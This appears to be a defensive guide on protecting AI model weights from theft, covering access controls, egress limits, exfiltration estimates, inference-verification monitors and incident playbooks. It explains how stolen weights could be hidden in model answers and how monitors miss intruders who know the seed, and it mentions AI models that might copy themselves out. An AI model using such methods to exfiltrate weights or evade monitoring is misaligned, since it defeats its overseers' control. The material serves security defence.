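Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a firm can put the weights behind an internal service limited to a few operations, such as answering a prompt or running a standard test. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools of this sort, which give no direct access to the weights. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can then misuse the model but can't copy the weights.

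The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further, confining the weights to "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only software the developer has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Experiments that don't need the weights, including those that AI models write and run themselves, take place outside it.

These rules most affect researchers who study a model's internal workings. They often write a few lines of code, look at the result and write a few more, so a review at each step could stretch an afternoon's work to two weeks. This creates strong pressure to add exceptions, and interfaces tend to become less secure as they grow. For example, an operation that returns a model's internal values for research may reveal the weights if someone calls it often enough. Even a well-designed interface has to release the model's answers,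 so a firm also needs to limit outbound data and check what the model sends.

### Insiders

An insider may already have passed every check described so far. To address this risk, Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. For the top two levels, it also interviews candidates and people who know them. In the most sensitive rooms, two authorised people must be present at all times.

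Privacy law in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely a firm can monitor its staff, and heavy monitoring can create the resentment it is meant to detect. NIST notes that some kinds of insider crime often follow visible trouble at work, such as continuing conflicts with colleagues, but says lawyers should be involved before a firm searches personnel records for such signs.

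Decoys are cheaper and less intrusive. Anthropic's plans include fake model weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so an alert that someone has opened them is very likely to be real. Few people should know which files are fake, because an insider who knows can avoid them.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections cover models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, the company amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude both sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's influence. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent.

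AI systems that work inside a company can be insiders too. Thiergart and colleagues count models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as insiders, but their draft has no controls specific to such models yet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that can block harmful actions by its own models. The simplest precaution, which a firm can take now, is to give an AI agent no more access to weights than an employee in the same job would get and not let it act as the second approver.

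### Testing by outsiders

A firm's own staff can miss weaknesses because they tend to test the system they believe they have. Anthropic planned to hire a range of outside teams to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. NIST's catalogue calls for exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out. A firm with a model could usefully store a harmless file as large as the weights in the same way as the weights, then give testers an ordinary employee's account and ask them to get the file out.

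Such tests find forgotten copies and approval rules that are not enforced. They disrupt researchers' work only a little, though the fixes may disrupt it more. A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems, because testers have only a few weeks and their contract restricts what they can touch, while real thieves have neither limit. The result also goes out of date when the firm next changes its systems.

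### What leading developers have promised

Anthropic gives the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety policy, relies on separate risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. In May 2026, the roadmap's goals included completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027, Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

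Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot guarantee a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It redacts the list of improvements from the public version of its roadmap because the details might help a thief. All its full-time employees can read the unredacted version, including any who might try to steal the weights.

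*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the roadmap goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. The dates can move easily. Anthropic had already moved one security target from May to September 2026 to concentrate on the broader improvements, which may well have been the right decision.

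In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviews can expose poor arguments in a report, but they don't replace having a team try to steal the weights as a test.

Delaying a product is stronger evidence of a company's priorities than setting a target date, because the delay costs money. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had postponed a release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

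Google DeepMind bases its security promises on RAND's scale, including the SL2 goal that Nevo criticised. OpenAI said in its joint statement with Anthropic that both companies had tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details. A customer comparing the three developers would have to ask each the same specific questions, such as how many people can read the weights without a second person's approval.

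### The SL5 Standard, and why it starts with buildings and chips

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, contains 43 controls in ten families, ranging from access control to the supply chain. It supplements NIST's general catalogue of controls. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

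Shielding buildings is one such measure. Computers give off faint radio signals that a well-equipped spy can use to reconstruct what they are processing. The draft therefore calls for windowless rooms with shielding in the walls, floor and ceiling, and for shielded racks as well for the machines that process the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Shielding is far easier to build into a new data centre than to add to one full of running machines.

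Chips take even longer to change. Before finalising the circuit, a manufacturer has to design in features such as a built-in identity key and memory that the host can't read. A developer that asks for them after the chip is on sale will have to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to negotiate with manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, and to test samples on delivery.

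Some of the design may be impractical. Each Weight Enclave must fit in one building and have no direct network link to another enclave, so large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks. Developers that train one model across several sites would have to change their methods or stop training that way. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether any long-distance link could be safe from a leading state.

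The timetable is also in doubt. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and SL5 is mainly meant to protect models with that ability. Yet in its roadmap, the company doubts that isolated networks will be feasible within one to two years. If both judgements are right, these models could arrive before the isolated networks needed to protect them. Frontier developers therefore have good reason to begin the slow work on isolation now, and to improve the ordinary controls they can put in place this year.

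### A proportionate set for the example firm

The hypothetical firm has chosen SL2 for the whole company and SL3 for its weights, training data and signing keys. The plan below and its numbers are invented. The plan is a start toward those levels, though RAND's full list for SL3 is longer.

| When | Control | What the firm does | Main cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | Fewer copies | Cuts 31 stored copies of the weights to five: a master, one per region and an offline backup | No checkpoints on laptops |
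| First month | Restricted access | Lets nine engineers request the file, with a colleague's approval, for four hours at a time | Waiting for approval |
| First three months | Encryption | Moves keys into a hardware security module and lists the algorithms on every backup | Very little |
| First three months | Narrow interface | Gives other staff an internal service for prompts and standard tests | Less freedom to experiment |
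| First three months | Insider controls | Removes leavers' access the same day, records every read of the weights and plants a decoy | Some monitoring |
| Within six months | New cryptography | Moves training data backups to post-quantum standards, then the rest | A few days of testing |
| Within a year | Outside test | Hires testers who start with an ordinary employee's account | Time to fix what they find |
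| Next server contract | Confidential computing | Tries it in one region before paying for all three | Harder fault-finding |

The firm applies the same access and encryption rules to the training data and signing keys. When it next trains a model, it could also use differential privacy, which RAND's checklist recommends. This method adds calibrated noise during training to limit how much any single record can influence the weights. Stolen weights would then reveal less about individual customers, though the model would probably be somewhat less accurate.

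The firm does not use shielded rooms or an isolated network, which would be expensive and make it impossible to serve customers over the internet. It also skips background interviews, except perhaps for the nine engineers.

Suppose an intruder now steals a support worker's password. The account can send prompts to the model but can't open the weight store, and a stolen backup would be unreadable without its key. The intruder's best remaining route is to take over an inference server, where the weights are readable in memory. Two of the three regions don't yet have confidential computing, so the firm would depend on detecting the transfer of 140 GB out of its network in those regions.

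## Estimating how long a theft would take and whether it would be noticed

An intruder who controls one of the hypothetical firm's inference servers can read the weights in its memory, but still has to send them somewhere. The transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. The weights take up 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, so an unrestricted link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) could transfer the whole model in 112 seconds, which is too fast for any security team to notice, understand and stop the theft.

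An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, slows the transfer down.

| Outbound speed | Weights (140 GB) | Training data (4 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s, no limit | 2 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 50 Mbit/s | 6 hours | 7 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 1 year |

The limit protects weights better than the firm's other assets. A thief needs nearly all of a model's weights to run it, but 1% of the training data could be all of one large customer's records. At 1 Mbit/s, a thief could transfer that much in under four days. A 32-byte signing key would get through any practical limit almost immediately.

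### Setting the limit from real traffic

If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they used. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives this as the reason for limiting egress. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even when the firm fails to detect an attack.

A firm can't set the limit lower than the traffic its customers need, which is a serious problem for the largest developers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB in size, so a limit alone would delay a theft by about a day. That is pessimistic for a single compromised site, because a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and somebody would notice. Large developers can also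 spread their traffic over several data centres and give each a smaller limit.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Their effectiveness depends largely on how much text a model produces over its lifetime relative to its size. Greenblatt expected limits to work less well for smaller models, which often serve far more requests for their size.

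The hypothetical firm has a fairly small model, but it also has little traffic. Suppose 200,000 people use the model each day and each receives ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes. The firm then sends 6 GB a day, or 2 GB from each of its three regions, and each region sends about 1 Mbit/s in its busiest hour. The firm limits each region to 2 Mbit/s and to 4 GB in any 24 hours, which leaves room for busy days and for the addressing and encryption data that travel with each message. Under these limits, an intruder would need about 34 days to send the full weight file out through one region. An intruder who controlled all three regions and sent a third of the file through each would need about 11 days.

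The firm can lower its limits further by sending less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them, and keeping systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the protected area. Text also compresses better than weights, so the firm can set a tighter limit without affecting customers by compressing its answers.

Software releases are harder to fit within the limit, because the firm has to copy each new version of the model from the master store to three regions, and a 140 GB file would take more than six days at 2 Mbit/s. The firm therefore needs a separate route that accepts only encrypted, signed model files, sends them only to its own servers, and opens only when two people approve. An attacker could use any such exception to get around the limit. Anthropic, which introduced what it called preliminary egress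 controls in May 2025, listed reducing exceptions to its security controls among its next steps.

Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection of intruders. The limits weren't yet low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, but Anthropic expects they eventually will be, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*.

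### A formula for theft through ordinary answers

Once a firm has restricted every other route, the model's answers still have to leave. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long a thief would need to get a model out this way. They assume that the intruder already controls an inference server and can read the weights, but can't enter the building. The firm inspects outgoing traffic for the expected format, so the intruder has to hide pieces of the weights in answers sent to accounts the thief controls. The theft then takes T days:

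T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the model in bits.
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, so c = 1 means no compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day.
- s is the share of those bits that can carry stolen data.

To estimate how many days a theft would take, T, divide the size of the stolen data in bits by the number of bits stolen per day. If the firm has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)^T.

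Brown and colleagues apply this to a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. For a text-only service, they set E at 240,000 bits (ten pages), N at 200,000, s at 0.1 and p at 0.001. The thief collects 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day. Stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and the chance of escaping detection for that long is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, about 0.2%. If the model is compressed to 1/32 of its size (c = 1/32), the theft takes about 188 days and the chance of escaping detection rises to 83%.

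Adding one image per user per day raises E to 12.24 million bits, 51 times its previous value. Adding half an hour of generated speech raises it to about 243 million bits.

| What each user receives daily | Time, uncompressed | Chance of escape | Time at c = 1/32 | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
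| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |

Some of these inputs favour the thief. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users and think a thief could control at most 0.2% of them, or 200,000 accounts, without being easy to spot. They also assume a value of p that implies the firm would take 1,000 days on average to notice. They acknowledge that keeping p the same however much the thief sends is a limitation, since a thief who sends more is probably easier to catch.

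If the firm improves its monitoring enough to raise p from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance that the 188-day theft goes undetected drops from 83% to 15%, but the chance for the 3.7-day theft drops only from 99.6% to 96%. Better monitoring therefore helps a firm much more if it has already made theft slow.

For the hypothetical firm, 0.2% of users is 400 accounts. At the same values of E and s, stealing its uncompressed model through text answers would take about 320 years, or about ten years at c = 1/32, so the firm should worry first about an ordinary upload. But if its answers also included images and speech on the scale in the table, the ten years would shrink to less than four days. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the weights physically separate from the systems that assemble the final output, so that the link out of the weight servers only has to carry text.

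### Why a large file is weak protection

The formula shows how much a thief gains by making the file smaller. Developers already compress models by a factor of two to four for everyday use, while keeping them quick to run. A thief can accept a damaged copy and spend time and money repairing it, so Brown and colleagues tested how much further models could be compressed under those conditions.

The researchers reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion parameters lost more, dropping from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter, though it was given a much smaller repair budget.

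There is less evidence for larger models. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B, the same size as the hypothetical firm's model, and found that its numbers stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits each. They lacked the resources to test whether the result still worked as a language model. They also call the 1/32 in their formula extreme, and the formula leaves out the computing a thief would have to do on the compromised server, which the firm might notice.

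These results are a good reason not to plan around the full file size, although they don't show that somebody could shrink a frontier model 32-fold and keep its abilities. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% more costly to compress. The hypothetical firm could reasonably plan for a file a sixteenth of the original size, or 8.75 GB. Its three regions may send a total of 12 GB in a day, so the daily limits would not slow an intruder who controlled all three. Only the 2 Mbit/s limits would, and the theft would take about three and a quarter hours instead of 11 days.

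### Re-running answers to check that the model wrote them

An egress limit restricts how much data leaves but not what it contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model really produced the answers being sent out. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to choose among them. The random numbers all come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can therefore reproduce the answer almost exactly, and an answer that an intruder has altered to carry stolen data will differ from the reproduction.

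In this design, a gateway between the inference server and the users records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server re-runs a random sample of these records with a trusted copy of the model, and security staff investigate large discrepancies. Checking an answer takes less server time than generating it, because the verification server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

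Reproductions are imperfect because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order when a server is busy. If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could affect about 2% of tokens. The verification server therefore accepts any token that was reasonably likely given the seed, so an intruder can still choose among the accepted ones. If k tokens are acceptable at some position, the choice can convey at most log₂ k bits, which is zero when only one is acceptable. Adding up these limits across an answer gives the most information the answer can leak without being flagged.

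Rinberg and colleagues tested four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited leakage to less than 0.5% of the information in the answers, which would make a theft take more than 200 times as long. If s in the formula falls from 0.1 to 0.005, the 188-day theft in the text-only case would take more than ten years. This estimate roughly combines two studies and doesn't extend to images or speech.

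The paper's example evidently uses "Gb" to mean gigabytes. It assumes a 1 TB model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, and the time needed to steal the model rises from about one day to over 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but at 1,000 gigabits a day, transferring 1 TB would take eight days. The researchers' own summary, *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, also describes a reduction from 1 TB a day to 5 GB a day.

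The false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags as dangerous, is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻², or 1%, in their abstract but as 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%, in their list of contributions. Their graphs show the rate in per cent, which suggests that the lower figure is right. The hypothetical firm sends roughly 1.3 billion tokens a day. If it checked 1% of them, it would get about 130,000 false flags a day at the higher rate and 1,300 at the lower, too many in either case to investigate each one.

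*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) confirms that single flags make a poor alarm. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine flags, so this later study tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers, and it missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

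The alternative method keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when answers contain more unexplained differences than honest traffic normally does, and triggers an alarm at 200. If the traffic still resembles the honest answers used for calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In tests, the method caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method caught none of them within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

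At that rate, the hypothetical firm's weights would take about 75 years to leak if every answer carried stolen data, or nearly five years if they were a sixteenth of the size. Leaking a 32-byte key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a dozen pages of text. The firm should therefore keep its private signing keys off the inference servers, which can check signatures with a public key.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder may control the whole inference server while an accomplice sends the prompts. Their scheme still requires the verification server to be uncompromised and unusable as a route for stealing the weights. The logs must be complete and protected from alteration. The intruder must not be able to influence the seeds, predict which answers will be checked, or signal in some other way, such as by varying the time between messages. The check offers no protection if one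 stolen administrator account controls both servers.

If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of about 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.01. The check may not recognise it, so a firm should sample many more.

Verification also creates a privacy risk. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI research institute MIRI, distinguishes limits that measure only the amount and rate of communication from taps that collect its content. Re-running answers requires the content, so the firm would have to store its customers' prompts and answers, which a thief might also want. The hypothetical firm probably shouldn't build such a system yet, because a thief could take data out through its text answers only very slowly. A frontier developer with a thousand times the traffic has a much stronger reason to build one.

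### Decoys, logs and unusual reads

Most thefts would probably be less subtle. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) considers a malicious insider who uses stolen credentials to download weights from the model registry, where a firm stores and labels its model versions. It recommends watching for unusually large reads, unexpected changes to which version is live, and jumps in outbound traffic soon after someone uses privileged access.

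Each of these events also happens for innocent reasons, especially on the day of a release, so the firm should look for combinations of them. The hypothetical firm already requires a colleague's approval for access to the weights, and each approval lasts four hours. Its monitoring software can raise an alert for any read without an approval. The firm should also phone the engineer if an approved read is followed by a large transfer to an unfamiliar address.

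The firm's decoy could be a file of random numbers stored next to its real checkpoints, with a similar name and size. Backup programs and virus scanners open files automatically, so staff have to exclude those programs from the alert to avoid false alarms. A decoy can reveal a thief who is still looking around and has not yet started transferring real weights out.

Inference servers are easier to monitor than office computers because they do only one job. Brown and colleagues point out that simple checks on outgoing messages can therefore find anomalies, though large swings in normal demand can hide an intruder's activity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a dedicated team that continuously reviews who can access each part of the model infrastructure and how they use that access, looking for anomalies and for permissions it can remove.

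The firm should keep logs for at least as long as the slowest theft it wants to catch would take. If it deletes them after 90 days, it will have lost the records of the first half of a 188-day theft by the time the theft ends. Full records are expensive to keep, but a daily total of the data sent to each account takes almost no space. The firm should store these records where an administrator of the inference servers can't edit them. Spotting customers who query a model heavily to copy its abilities is a separate problem, because they receive only genuine answers.

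### Comparing the theft with the response

A firm can judge its limits and alarms together with one rule:

time to steal > time to detect + time to act

Time to detect runs from when the first data leaves until somebody recognises the alert as a probable theft. Time to act runs from then until the data stops flowing. The firm should use slow but realistic figures, such as those for a holiday weekend, because a thief can choose the date. It can measure both times during the outside test it has planned.

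Suppose the hypothetical firm needs two hours to detect a theft and another hour to find someone with the authority to disconnect the servers. A full-size file would take 11 days to transfer out, which gives the firm ample time to stop the theft. If the thief sends the 8.75 GB version out through all three regions, the firm has about a quarter of an hour to spare, which is too little.

The company could hire more night staff, but changing the limits on outgoing traffic is cheaper. Its three regions are busiest at different hours, so their combined traffic might never exceed 1.5 Mbit/s. In that case, a shared limit of 2 Mbit/s would serve customers as well as three separate limits, and a thief would need nearly ten hours to copy out the smaller file.

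The firm can also automate its first response. Anthropic says its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Rinberg and colleagues suggest starting by temporarily reducing how much data the suspected accounts or systems can send. A false alarm would then slow some customers for a while, whereas disconnecting a region would cut off every customer there.

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts by speed. Some finish before any person can intervene, for example when an intruder controls 10,000 servers and takes a small piece of the model from each. Only a fixed limit or an automatic block can stop these thefts. A theft that lasts days or weeks gives responders time to investigate. One that lasts years may yield a model no longer worth having, although any customer data the weights have memorised could still be sensitive.

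The rule is harder to satisfy for training data, because a thief can profit from a small part of it. Transferring one gigabyte of customer records out at 2 Mbit/s would take just over an hour, well under the firm's three hours. But inference servers don't need the training data, so the firm can keep it in a separate store with no direct route to the internet.

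## Writing the response plan and rehearsing it

The hypothetical firm needs three hours to detect and stop a theft, and it spends one of them finding someone with the authority to disconnect its servers. The analyst who sees the alert knows which servers to cut off, but not whether analysts are allowed to do it. A response plan settles such questions in advance, and rehearsals show whether the people it names can carry it out.

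### Who may declare an incident and who may switch off the model

Declaring an incident wakes people up and starts a record of who did what. The firm can cancel the declaration an hour later with little harm, so the plan should let the most junior person who watches the alerts declare an incident without asking anybody.

Taking a model offline costs money and annoys customers, so managers tend to keep that decision for themselves. A rough calculation suggests they shouldn't. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss that disconnecting would prevent, and C the cost of the outage. Disconnecting is worthwhile when

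p × L > C

Suppose that an outage in one region costs the hypothetical firm $15,000 an hour, that checking an alert takes four hours, and that a theft of the weights would cost $20 million. C is then $60,000, and the firm should disconnect the region whenever the chance of a real theft is above 0.3%. This threshold is low enough that someone less senior than the chief executive can decide whether an alert exceeds it.

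But the formula treats each alert separately. If an alert like this went off every week, the outages would cost over $3 million a year, and customers who need a reliable service would leave. The firm should therefore start with something cheaper, such as slowing the suspect server's traffic, and disconnect a region only if it has stronger evidence. Its plan defines three severity levels and the power that applies at each.

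| Severity | Evidence | Who declares it | What that person may do without further approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One odd sign, such as outbound traffic that customers' requests don't explain | Analyst on duty | Slow the traffic and investigate |
| 2 | Two odd signs together, or an unapproved read of the weights or the decoy file | Analyst on duty | Disconnect one region |
| 1 | Signs in several regions, or proof that weights, training data or signing keys have left | Incident commander | Disconnect all three regions |

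The incident commander has the authority to direct the response. The firm trains three people for the role and calls all of them at once. If each has an 80% chance of answering a weekend call within ten minutes, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is 0.2³, or under 1%. That chance will be higher on a public holiday, because all three may be travelling. The commander informs the chief executive of a severity 1 incident but doesn't wait for permission.

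An analyst who expects to be blamed for a false alarm will hesitate even when the table allows them to act. The firm should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for disconnecting a region in good faith.

Software needs limits on its authority too. IBM (2026) surveyed 602 organisations that had suffered breaches and found that more than half used AI agents to detect and contain threats. The hypothetical firm lets its monitoring software slow traffic, but only a person may disconnect a region. Reconnecting a region takes two people, since an intruder would benefit from a hasty reconnection.

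### Phone numbers, outside help and records

An intruder who controls the company's email can read responders' messages as they plan. The company therefore keeps a paper contact list with personal phone numbers, and sets up a messaging group whose accounts don't depend on its login system. The list also includes the cloud provider's emergency line and the company's largest customers.

Attackers can also fake phone calls. Deepfake impersonation made up 45% of the AI-driven attacks in IBM's survey, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Staff should call the person back on the number in the paper list before acting on an urgent instruction, especially one to reconnect something.

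Before an incident, the company signs contracts with a law firm and with forensic specialists, who reconstruct what an intruder did. The contracts should set a maximum response time that also applies at weekends. Outsiders can't replace the company's own responders, who know which traffic is normal. Internal teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers, according to *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026). That may be partly because companies call in outsiders for the harder cases.

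Investigators can use only the records that the firm was already keeping when the intruder arrived. The plan should list each kind of record, where it is, how long the firm keeps it and who can retrieve it at night.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

A firm can start with the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which adapts NIST's response cycle to AI systems and leaves ordinary incident response to existing guides. The coalition brings together AI and security specialists from industry under OASIS, a standards body.

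The framework sorts security incidents into five domains:

- Data incidents include poisoned training data and theft of the records in it.
- Model incidents include stolen weights and hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model.
- Deployment incidents include prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions.
- Infrastructure incidents include an intruder gaining administrator access.
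- User interaction incidents include people using a model to write malicious software.

The framework's category for model theft covers "stealing of model weights and architecture", but its example is someone reverse engineering a chatbot to replicate its behaviour. These events need different responses. A firm can close the account of a customer who is copying its model by asking it questions, but an intruder on an inference server may not have a customer account. The hypothetical firm should write a separate playbook (a set of steps for one type of incident) for each.

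The coalition lists twelve items to log as telemetry, the records a system produces about its own activity. They include the time, the identity of the user or machine, the prompt, the answer, the model version, and any outside tools the model used. The coalition recommends keeping the raw answers because a model generally won't produce the same answer twice. These records suit an investigation into a manipulated chatbot, but the list doesn't include how much data leaves a server or who opened the weight file, so a firm worried about theft has to add both.

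A role matrix lists each activity and marks roles as responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the decision), consulted or informed. In the coalition's example, the incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the shutdown, lawyers are among those consulted, and the communications team is kept informed. Lawyers are accountable for statements to outsiders.

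The example matrix calls for consulting a lawyer before the shutdown. That could take longer than the theft, so the hypothetical firm informs its lawyer afterwards. The matrix also has no column for the security analyst or network engineer who would probably act first. The coalition expects firms to adapt the matrix.

Each playbook should have six parts: the incident type, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, containment steps, eradication and recovery procedures, and a communication plan with messages managers have approved in advance. The coalition supplies six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that lets software carry out some of the steps. One detects poisoned training data, one handles prompt injection, one covers stolen cloud credentials, and three deal with attackers who corrupt the memory or reference documents a model consults.

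The samples are best read as outlines. The one for poisoned training data scans a dataset, asks a person to review the results and then ends, with no step for handling poisoned data. The other five use a "decision" step that is missing from the framework's own list of CACAO step types, so software that follows the standard might reject them.

The coalition lists "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook but doesn't provide a full playbook for stolen weights. The closest sample covers cloud credentials, in which responders isolate the compromised machine and disable its keys, then check its permissions and work out how much data got out.

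### OWASP's guide

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) three months earlier. A panel of experts wrote it for security staff who don't know much about generative AI, so it focuses more on diagnosis. After describing five real cases, the guide explains how to tell an AI incident from an ordinary cyber incident, with criteria for each layer of an AI system.

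The distinction is hard to draw. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes OWASP as saying that there is no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. The firm's slides loosely group incidents into attacks on the AI, misuse of the AI or its data, and malfunctions.

The first steps after a theft of weights are the same as for any large theft of data, so they don't depend on the answer. OWASP's five cases involve chatbots and assistants that misled a customer, turned offensive, leaked data or ran an attacker's code. The hypothetical firm can use OWASP's criteria when its model behaves strangely and the coalition's six-part structure for its playbooks, but it has to write its own playbook for stolen weights.

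### A playbook for stolen weights

The invented firm's playbook fits on one page, and everyone on call has a printed copy. Any of these events starts it:

- Someone reads the weight file without an approval, or opens the decoy.
- A large transfer to an unfamiliar address follows an approved read.
- A region sends data at its limit for 30 minutes and customers' requests don't explain it.
- An outsider claims to have the weights or to have seen them online.

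| Time since the alert | Action | Decision owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Halve the suspect region's outbound limit and call the analyst | Automatic |
| 10 minutes | Compare the alert with approved reads and planned releases; declare an incident unless one of them explains it | Analyst on duty |
| 15 minutes | Disconnect the region from the internet but leave its servers switched on | Analyst on duty |
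| 25 minutes | Take charge on the outside phone line; keep anyone under suspicion off the call | Incident commander |
| 30 minutes | Decide whether to disconnect the other regions; close the route for new model versions; suspend all access to the weight store | Incident commander |
| 1 hour | Inform the chief executive and the lawyers, who start tracking legal deadlines | Incident commander |
| 2 hours | Replace every password and key that could open the weight store | Head of infrastructure |
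| 4 hours | Save the servers' memory and logs; add up the unexplained outbound data | Head of security |
| 6 hours | Decide whether to treat the weights as stolen | Incident commander |
| 24 hours | Decide whether to restore full service | Chief executive |

If the alert came two hours after the transfer began and the commander disconnected every region at the 30-minute mark, at most about 6.5 GB could have left. That is less than the 8.75 GB the firm assumes for a compressed copy of its model.

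The coalition's framework advises making forensic copies before containment. The playbook departs from the framework in this one respect, because copying a server's memory while it is still connected gives the thief more time to transfer data. Disconnecting the server from the network but leaving it powered on stops the transfer and preserves the contents of memory for investigators.

At six hours, the commander treats the weights as stolen unless the records show that less than 8.75 GB of unexplained data left. If the records are missing, the commander has to assume theft, which gives the firm a strong reason to keep records.

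### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible for the response talk through an invented incident step by step. The hypothetical firm gathers about ten of them for three hours, including an analyst, two incident commanders, a lawyer and someone who looks after customers. A facilitator reads out one piece of news at a time. Participants may not use company email or chat, and they actually dial the numbers on the paper list.

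| Exercise clock | New information | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:10 | Region 2 has sent data at its limit for half an hour, though few of its customers are awake | Is this severity 3 or severity 2? |
| 02:20 | Someone opened the decoy file at 01:55; the first incident commander doesn't answer the phone | Does the analyst disconnect region 2 alone, and who takes command? |
| 02:50 | A bank that uses the model to screen payments calls to say the screening has stopped | Does region 2 stay offline, and what may staff tell the bank? |
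| 03:30 | An engineer's account read the weight file at 20:40 with a colleague's approval, but the engineer was on a flight | Do both people lose access and leave the call? |
| 04:10 | A caller who sounds like the chief executive orders region 2 back online | How does the team check who is calling? |
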